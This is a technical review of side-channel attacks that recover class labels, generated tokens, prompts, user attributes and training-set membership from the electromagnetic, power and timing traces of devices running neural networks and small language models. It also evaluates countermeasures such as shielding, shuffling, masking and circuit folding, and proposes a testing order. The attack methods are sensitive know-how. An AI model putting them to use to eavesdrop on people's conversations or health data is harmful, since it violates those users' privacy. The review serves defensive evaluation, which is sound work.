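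Llama 3.2 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256. If all tokens were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for one of ten image classes. Real text is more predictable, so an attacker can use the surrounding tokens to narrow down each choice. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that uses this predictability. The attacker observes the processor's cache from another program on the same machine, groups tokens with similar cache activity, and trains a language model to turn the sequence of groups back into text.

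Prompts are harder to recover token by token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes another cache attack and points out that the model processes prompt tokens in parallel, so an observer sees them out of order. An electromagnetic probe is likely to have a similar problem, because emissions from different prompt tokens overlap in time.

### The pilot on Qwen2-0.5B

Liu and colleagues ran a first test on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They ran the model on a Raspberry Pi 5 with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary processors. Longer answers produced longer traces, so the length of a trace reveals the number of output tokens.

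The number of tokens a language model outputs can be sensitive by itself. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studied language models that classify a text and explain their answer. The explanations tend to be longer for some classes than for others, especially if the example answers in the prompt also differ in length. With such examples, an attack that measured only response times over the internet identified the class GPT-4o chose 74.7 percent of the time.

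Liu and colleagues then tried to distinguish two tokens. They gave the model the same prompt and compared runs whose first output token was "H", the start of "Happiness", with runs whose first output token was "Sad", the start of "Sadness". The t-statistic for traces of the next step, which takes this token as input, crossed the usual threshold of 4.5.

As with image classes, a difference between average traces does not mean that an attacker can identify the token from a single trace. The attacker also has to choose among far more than two tokens. If any two tokens could be told apart 99 percent of the time, an average of about 0.5 wrong tokens would match the trace better than the right one when there are 50 candidates, and about 1,280 would when there are 128,256. The test also doesn't show whether the difference comes from the token a step starts with or the token it chooses, because changing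 the first usually changes the second.

### Recognising fifty words

Alhalawani and colleagues then recovered tokens from single traces of Llama 3.2 1B, also on a Raspberry Pi 5 running llama.cpp. They prompted the model to output only "hello" followed by a keyword, so the keyword was always the second token. They used 50 keywords related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", and recorded 2,415 traces of each.

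They kept only the last part of each step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here **h** is the final hidden representation, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the text so far. W is a matrix of weights with one row per token, and **z** contains the 128,256 scores. The chip multiplies each number in **h** by 128,256 weights, about 263 million multiplications in all. In the small network from *Kraken*, the chip multiplied each pixel at most 288 times. The greater repetition here may be why a single trace is enough.

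To locate the leak more precisely, the team hid parts of each spectrogram from the trained classifier. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when they hid certain regions in the middle third of the recording, at frequencies below 150 MHz. They match this period to the multiplications, which the chip performs after loading weights and before rescaling the results. They had cropped away the model's 16 main blocks, so the test doesn't show whether those blocks leak less.

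The classifier identified the right word in 97.2 percent of test traces, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Eight networks given raw traces instead of spectrograms scored only 5.3 to 6.6 percent, though the largest had 1.16 billion parameters. ScaAR's four-layer network did well on raw traces of image classifiers, so success with raw traces from one kind of victim does not guarantee success with another.

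Most of the failed networks had a top-1 accuracy of about 6 percent and a top-5 accuracy of about 30 percent. A network that could sort the traces into three groups, but had to guess within each group, would score exactly 6 percent (3/50) and 30 percent (15/50). The groups might reflect something about the words, or they might be three recording sessions. Alhalawani and colleagues do not report the order they recorded the words in. If they recorded one word at a time, drift could have raised the successful classifier's score as well.

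The task was also easier than recognising "dog". Every trace of "cancer" came from the same prompt, so the model repeated an identical computation 2,415 times, whereas each dog picture was different. The hidden representation depends on the prompt as well as the word. The team compared representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average was 0.82 for the same word after different prompts and 0.71 for different words after the same prompt. The team wrote 17 prompt templates for this comparison but doesn't report classifier accuracy on a template left out of training, which would show whether the attack recognises a word in a new sentence.

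The classifier could not correctly identify medical words outside the 50 it had learned, but its confidence was often as high for them as for those 50. The team notes that an attacker could still infer from high confidence that the conversation is about health.

### Predicting the hidden representation

Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second network to predict **h** from the spectrogram so that they could identify words outside the list. Llama's weights are public, so an attacker can multiply the predicted **h** by W and rank all 128,256 tokens. For words in the training set, this method worked nearly as well as the classifier, given enough traces. The figures are percentages of test traces for which the first choice was correct.

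| Training traces per word | Classifier, choosing among 50 words | Hidden representation, choosing among 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 93.8 | 64.6 |
| 1,000 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.2 | 94.3 |

The method is meant to recover words that were not in the training data, and the team tested it on 25 such words. At first, the correct token had a median rank of 1,327 and was in the top 100 for 11.8 percent of traces. Hidden representations of different words have much in common, so the team subtracted their average and trained the network to predict only the remainder. The median rank improved to 443.

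The team then changed the training loss. They multiplied each predicted **h** by W to score the whole vocabulary, applied cross-entropy to those scores, and added a penalty for the highest-scoring wrong token. This brought the right token's median rank to 54 and put it in the top 100 for 67.0 percent of traces.

However, the correct token never ranked in the top five, probably because the 50 training words took most of the highest ranks. The correct token's median rank was 54, just below those 50 places. With one prompt per word, the training traces contain only 50 distinct hidden representations, so the network had little opportunity to learn to interpolate between them.

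It is also unclear how much of the ranking comes from the trace. A network trained on health words may rank other health words highly whatever trace it receives, and unseen words from the same field did rank better than others. A simple control would rank the tokens using the average prediction over all traces. If the unseen words still had a median rank near 54, the trace would be adding almost no information to the ranking.

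If the trace does provide the information, a shortlist of 100 would reduce the uncertainty about a token from 17 bits to less than 7. A language model could then use the shortlists for neighbouring tokens to choose among the candidates, as in *Detokenization Leaks*. Alhalawani and colleagues tested single words, so this remains untried on electromagnetic traces.

The hidden representation is an intermediate value rather than an attribute label, though the attack still needs no leakage model. To get the representation's 2,048 numbers, a tester has to run the same model, with the same weights, on the same prompt and read them from memory, because they cannot be worked out from an output such as "cancer" alone. The tester also needs W to turn a prediction into words. If the victim uses a privately retrained version of the model, the attacker's copy will give different numbers, and the team did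 not test how much that matters.

### From the hidden representation to the prompt

The hidden representation also depends on the prompt, so Alhalawani and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct the prompt from it. They produced about 2.6 million training pairs by running public texts through Llama, without recording any traces. Given hidden representations predicted from 1,024 traces, the trained model reproduced the keyword exactly in 88.7 percent of cases, usually in a paraphrase such as "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words". Its mistakes included shortening "influenza" to "influen" and turning "sadness" into "sleep".

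Every prompt in this test had the same wording apart from the keyword, which was also the word the model output, so the result shows little beyond recovery of the output token. Showing that the traces reveal a user's request would require prompts that ask for different things, such as a translation and a summary.

### Facts about the user

A label can also describe the person who wrote the text. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size set of numbers, the recurrent state, and measured power rather than electromagnetic emissions. In one experiment, an FPGA performed a single operation on the recurrent state of a Qwen model that had read a private history. The attack identified which of four private conditions the history contained for 49 of 64 new people. Guessing would get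 16 right, and a control in which the chip processed public data got 18. The experiment used 6,400 recordings per person, including the controls, so it was far from a single-trace attack.

In another experiment, an attacker with an ordinary user account read the total power of a data-centre GPU while a language model continued public text. The private history affected which parts of the model ran, and therefore how long the computation took. From this, Fu and colleagues estimated the ages of 60 fictional authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. Each estimate required more than five minutes of repeated measurement. When a service kept each user's whole conversation memory, as a real one would, the error rose to 9.6 years. Both experiments assume that the attacker knows the model and can profile it with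 labelled histories.

### Was this input in the training set?

Membership inference means determining whether a particular input was in a network's training data. Membership can be private even if the input is not. For example, if a hospital trained a network only on scans of cancer patients, showing that someone's scan was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* describes an attack that uses power traces from two kinds of microcontroller. The attacker has an image and knows its true class. He submits the image to the device and records the power consumption. Because he can submit the same image again, he can repeat the measurement, and the researchers averaged five runs for each image.

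The attacker does not know the victim's training set, so he trains his own networks, called shadow models, whose training sets he knows. He needs to know the victim's architecture and have pictures from a source similar to that of the victim's training set. The team trained four shadow models and recorded traces for 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members on each, in random order, for a total of 16,000 labelled traces. They aligned the traces to the end of the inference, kept the last 10,000 or 20,000 samples, and reduced these to 50 principal components. A separate set of decision trees for each picture class then predicted membership. The method is profiled, but it does not use raw traces or a deep network to predict membership.

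The team reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for fully connected victim networks on the faster microcontroller, alongside two attacks with access to the network's output.

| Pictures | Victim's accuracy on training pictures / new pictures (%) | AUC from power | AUC from class probabilities | AUC from whether the answer is correct |
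|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 / 92.2 | 0.619 | 0.658 | 0.536 |
| FashionMNIST | 99.9 / 83.2 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.586 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 / 25.5 | 0.796 | 0.879 | 0.792 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.9 / 19.0 | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.869 |

The attack was most successful on networks that had largely memorised their training pictures. The CINIC-10 network correctly classified 93.9 percent of its training pictures but only 19.0 percent of new ones, so a correct answer is already strong evidence of membership. With only correctly classified pictures, the AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685. The traces therefore still contain some information about membership, probably because they reflect the network's confidence, which is usually higher on training pictures.

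The team tested this explanation by predicting correctness and confidence directly from the traces. The AUC for correctness was only 0.650, which seems too low to explain the membership AUC of 0.907. The gap may exist because the attacker knows the true class. The traces often reveal the predicted class, so someone who knows that the picture shows a dog can check whether the network answered "dog". The correctness test used the traces without the true class.

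All the victim networks in the table were trained on only 2,000 small greyscale pictures, and more training data weakened the attack. On MNIST, the AUC was 0.794 when the victim had trained on 200 pictures and 0.568 when it had trained on 5,000. A high AUC also does not make the attack reliable for individual pictures. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of non-members, the attack found 19.7 percent of members for CINIC-10 and 1.4 percent for MNIST, where chance would find 1 percent.

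An electromagnetic probe might pick up this leak too, but the team did not test one.

### How much each label requires

The labels are listed here by how much the tester must know about the victim network to produce them, from least to most.

| Label | What the tester needs to produce it |
|---|---|
| Attribute of the input, such as "dog" or the author's age | Inputs whose attribute is already known |
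| Output class, generated word or number of output tokens | The victim network's output for each profiling input |
| Membership in the training set | The list of training data or, for an outsider, the architecture and similar data for training shadow models |
| Hidden representation | The victim network's exact weights and the full input |
| Exact value at one moment, as in many template attacks | The weights, the number format and the order of operations |

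Labels that require more knowledge of the model do not always take more effort to produce. Anyone can download Llama's weights and compute millions of hidden representations, while membership labels may require training several networks and recording traces from each. A developer testing their own product can produce every label in the table, so a published attack that uses one of the last three labels may work well in the developer's laboratory but be infeasible for an outsider with a probe.

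## Reducing the leakage and testing whether it has fallen

A designer can reduce leakage by weakening the signal, shifting it in time, or changing the numbers the chip computes. Most published protections for neural networks are designed to stop correlation attacks on the weights. An attribute attack doesn't need exact values, known inputs or precise alignment, so a protection that removes one of these may do little against it. In their threat model, Liu and colleagues assume the device has no protection against leakage.

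### Shielding and added noise

A metal shield lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by weakening the field that reaches the probe, and a noise generator lowers it by adding random activity. For example, if the average readings of two equally common classes are two standard deviations apart, doubling the noise variance raises the error rate from 16 to 24 percent.

Extra profiling traces cannot remove this noise, because it is in the single trace the attacker gets while the network processes a user's photo. The attacker may be able to avoid it by moving the probe. On the FPGA board, Liu and colleagues found their best signal at a capacitor on the back, which a shield over the chip alone would not cover.

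In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues name shielding, an unsteady clock and masking as possible defences, and expect strong protection to require a combination of them. They did not test any of the three.

### Random delays and shuffled operations

A chip can insert idle instructions or vary its clock so that an operation falls at a different sample in each trace. This disrupts a correlation attack, but the idle instructions slow inference. Training an attack network on randomly shifted traces can make it robust to these delays.

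Shuffling performs the same operations in a different order in every run. In the shuffled neuron that Mikulec and colleagues tested, a given multiplication happens at a given moment in only one run out of 784, so its correlation with the signal at that moment is 784 times lower. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, so an attack needs about 615,000 times as many traces as without shuffling. If the attacker first adds up the amplitudes at all 784 moments, the sum always includes the target, and the attack needs only about 784 times as many traces, assuming the moments are equally noisy.

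Shuffling may weaken an attribute attack much less, because it leaves some totals unchanged. If the signal follows the number of 1-bits in each product, its total over the layer is the same in any order, so it would still reflect the difference in non-zero pixels between a handwritten 1 and an 8. The neuron's final sum would also be unchanged. Shuffling does hide where the bright pixels are, so it should still make many classes harder to separate.

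### Constant running time

Running time can reveal a class even without a probe. In *Whispering MLaaS*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2023) traced such a leak to max pooling in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. PyTorch's code went through each window one value at a time and updated the stored maximum whenever it met a larger value. A window with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 takes four updates in that order, but only one in reverse. The number of updates therefore depends on the picture.

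The team timed a small network on CIFAR-10 and ran a t-test on every pair of classes. On one processor, the running times differed for 42 of the 45 pairs. The running time of one max-pooling layer alone differed for 43 pairs, and that of the other differed for 40.

A classifier trained on these timings recognised the class with 99.35 percent accuracy, but each prediction used 50,000 inferences, from 100 pictures of one class run 500 times each. If the team used the same 100 pictures for training and testing, as its description suggests, the classifier could also have learned those particular pictures. A later measurement with 2,000 different pictures per class is better evidence that the class affects running time, because the ten classes still had different averages.

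The repair stores both the old maximum and the new value in a temporary array, then copies the larger one back, so every value takes the same number of steps. A new classifier, trained on timings from the repaired network, was right 12 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The victim network's accuracy did not change.

Shukla and colleagues say their countermeasure adds about 1 to 2 milliseconds per inference, which they call slight. But in their timing plots, processing an image took only about 0.7 to 0.8 milliseconds, so the countermeasure could more than double the running time of a small network.

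The repair may also have left a little leakage. The team treats a layer as safe if fewer than half of the class pairs differ, because it considers this no better than guessing. But if the class had no effect, a given pair would cross the threshold of 4.5 less than once in 100,000 tests. After the repair, 7 of the 45 pairs still differed in one pooling layer and 14 in the other. Either some dependence on the class remains, or the measuring conditions drifted between classes.

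A fixed running time does not hide the data from a probe, because the chip still processes different values at each step. It might even help an electromagnetic attack slightly by keeping the traces aligned. Shukla and colleagues themselves warn that constant-time code may be vulnerable to newer techniques. They cite Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack that turns differences in power consumption into differences in running time.

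### Masking

A masked chip splits each secret value into random shares and computes on the shares. Suppose the chip's arithmetic wraps around at 1,024 and a pixel has the value 200. The chip draws a random number, such as 700, and uses 700 and 524 as the shares, because they add up to 1,224, which wraps around to 200. To multiply the pixel by a weight of 3, the chip multiplies each share by 3, which gives 52 and 548 after wrapping around. These add up to 600, the correct product.

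Each share by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,023, whatever the pixel's value. An attacker therefore has to combine the signal from both shares, and the noise in both makes this harder, especially with only one trace.

The activation function is harder to mask than a multiplication. ReLU depends on whether the complete sum is positive, which can't be determined from either share alone, so the chip needs extra operations to check the sign without combining the shares. *Double Strike* (2026) describes masking as provably secure but with a quadratic increase in overhead, which usually means that the overhead grows with the square of the number of shares. Four shares would then require about four times the overhead of two.

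To protect an attribute, the chip has to mask the pixels and everything it computes from them. Some designs might split only the weights, which a competitor would want to steal, into random shares and multiply each share by the unmasked pixel. A black pixel has the value zero, so all its products would be zero regardless of the shares, and the trace could still reveal how much of the picture is black.

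### Spreading the work over more clock cycles

FINN, the tool that generated the circuits in the 2026 study, lets a designer choose how many multipliers work in parallel. With more folding, the circuit uses fewer multipliers and takes more clock cycles. Liu and colleagues built the same CIFAR-10 classifier with three levels of folding and trained an attack network for each.

| Folding | Attack accuracy (%) | Pictures per second | Time per picture (ms) | Probe position |
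|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2 | 3,144 | 0.32 | A |
| Medium | 39.2 | 1,531 | 0.65 | A |
| High | 26.6 | 241 | 4.14 | B |

The comparison between low and medium folding is more reliable because the probe was in the same position for both. With 1,000 test traces each, the 11-point difference is about five standard errors. The change in folding also halved the throughput.

High folding cut throughput by another 84 percent, and its effect on leakage is less certain. The team could observe this design's emissions only at position B, where the signal was weaker and noisier. Some of the fall in the attack's accuracy may therefore come from the measurement, and an attacker with a better probe or position might recover some of the lost accuracy. The traces may also have been incomplete. At 2.5 billion samples a second, a 4.14-millisecond inference produces about 10 million samples, but the team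 says its traces generally ranged from 500,000 to 5 million. If that range includes the high-folding design, the attack network received at most about half of each inference.

Even so, 26.6 percent is far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. High folding reduced the measured leakage without removing it, and the classifier ran 13 times slower than with low folding.

Folding plausibly weakens the class signal because fewer circuits switch at once. But it could also make the weights easier to steal, because parallel multipliers helped hide them from the correlation attacks by Brosch and colleagues. A designer protecting both the user's data and the weights would have to test the folded circuit against both attacks.

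### Do look-up tables leak less?

Liu and colleagues also suggest that circuits leak less when they use look-up tables for both storage and arithmetic. The attack identified the class in 34.57 percent of cases on that design and in 38.10 to 39.60 percent on the three designs that used dedicated memory blocks, dedicated multipliers or both. The team says this may be because look-up tables use less power, but that further experiments are needed.

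The folding results cast doubt on the effect. The medium-folding design and the design with look-up tables for everything both processed 1,531.32 pictures a second, so they appear to be the same configuration. Yet the attack scored 39.2 percent in one results table and 34.57 percent in the other, a difference about as large as the claimed benefit.

The position of the probe could explain the apparent advantage of look-up tables. In the caption of the team's photograph, the probe is at position B for the look-up-table design, but according to the text, only the high-folding design leaked mainly there. The 34.57 percent may therefore have come from position B and the 39.2 percent from position A. To settle the question, a tester could build each design several times with different placements on the chip and record every build at both positions.

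### Why the attack network must be retrained

After adding a protection, a tester has to train a new attack network on traces from the protected product, because an attacker can buy the product and do the same. If the old network's accuracy falls to chance on the new traces, that shows only that the traces have changed, not that the leak is gone. On the four FINN designs, attack networks usually failed on a design they had not been trained on, although every design leaked.

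On ciphers, networks have learned to overcome both random delays, as in the experiments of Cagli and colleagues, and masks. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, the preprint of *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, worked out how a network can defeat masking. Its training labels contained the secret byte *x* but not the random mask *m*. The chip handled the mask and the masked byte:

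y = x ⊕ m

The operation ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so *x* has an odd number of 1s exactly when *m* and *y* together have an odd number. On CHES_CTF, a public collection of cipher traces, the network first learned to separate bytes with many 1s from bytes with few, and later also learned to separate odd counts from even ones.

The team then examined the activations inside the network. Plotted along the two directions in which the activations varied most, the traces formed a grid, with each direction corresponding to the number of 1s in one share. To test this, the team fixed one direction at the value for a share with no 1s. XORing a byte with zero leaves it unchanged, so the network's output should then depend only on the other share. It did, so the team could estimate the number of 1s in each share for individual traces, and then find when the chip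 processed the mask and the masked byte.

A designer can use such an analysis to identify which operations to repair. However, it requires a working attack, and on ASCAD, where the masking is more complicated, the team only partly recovered the masks.

Masking may be harder to defeat when the label is an attribute such as "dog". In the cipher attack, the label fixes the value of *x*, so the network can learn how the two shares combine to give *x*. A network trained on the label "dog" would have to find useful combinations among values that vary from photo to photo. This makes masking the most promising of these protections, but measuring how well it works requires a test with a retrained network.

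### Recent work on protected neural networks

In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a neural network with side-channel protection, but there are now several. *Double Strike* reports breaking protections based on approximation, such as MACPruning, which skips some calculations to withhold information about the weights from the attacker. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) cites 2024 research on power leakage caused by heat in masked networks.

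An attacker who can read the random order from the trace can undo shuffling. To address this, *Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a side-channel-resistant version of Fisher-Yates, the standard algorithm for putting a list in random order. *ShuffleV* (2025) builds shuffling into a processor, which its team implemented on an FPGA and tested with correlation attacks on AES and a neural network. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about protecting edge TPUs, chips that run neural networks on small devices. It cites earlier masked designs, including MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET.

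There appears to be no test, in these papers or elsewhere, of a masked or shuffled neural network against an attack that uses attribute labels. A defence's success against a correlation attack is only weak evidence that it would stop an attribute attack. MACPruning, for example, has to keep the victim network accurate, so the remaining calculations must still carry information about the class. Another defence places a small extra network in front of the victim so that an attacker trying to recover a layer's weights no longer knows that layer's exact inputs, but an attribute attack doesn't use those inputs.

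### An order of tests

Liu and colleagues recommend making their attack a standard step in evaluating neural network hardware. For a protected device, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the attribute and measure the unprotected device first. If the attack fails there too, the comparison says nothing about the protection.
2. Record both versions with the same pictures in random order, alternating between versions. Search for the best probe position separately for each one.
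3. Compare running times between classes, then run TVLA and a test of whole distributions. These are quick and can show where a leak remains.
4. Train new attack networks on the protected traces, with random shifts and more than one network design. Spend at least as much effort on tuning as for the unprotected device.
5. Switch off the randomness, for example by setting every mask to zero, and train again. If the attack now succeeds, the recording and training work, and the masks were what stopped it.
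6. Increase the number of profiling traces and plot the accuracy. Report it with its margin of error, alongside the cost in speed, chip area and energy.

If the attack fails at step 4 but succeeds at step 5, the protection has stopped these attack networks with this many traces. The attack might still succeed with a longer training run, another probe position or another attribute. On CHES_CTF, for example, Karayalçin and colleagues' results stayed flat for about 15 epochs before the network suddenly began to learn, so a tester who stopped after ten would have found no leak.

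A leak can also be too small for the test to detect but large enough for an attacker to use. Suppose an attack network distinguishes two equally common classes with 51 percent accuracy. With 1,000 test traces, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish this accuracy from guessing. But a medical monitor may process data from the same patient 10,000 times. If the errors are independent, an attacker who records every run and takes the majority prediction will be right about 98 percent of the time.
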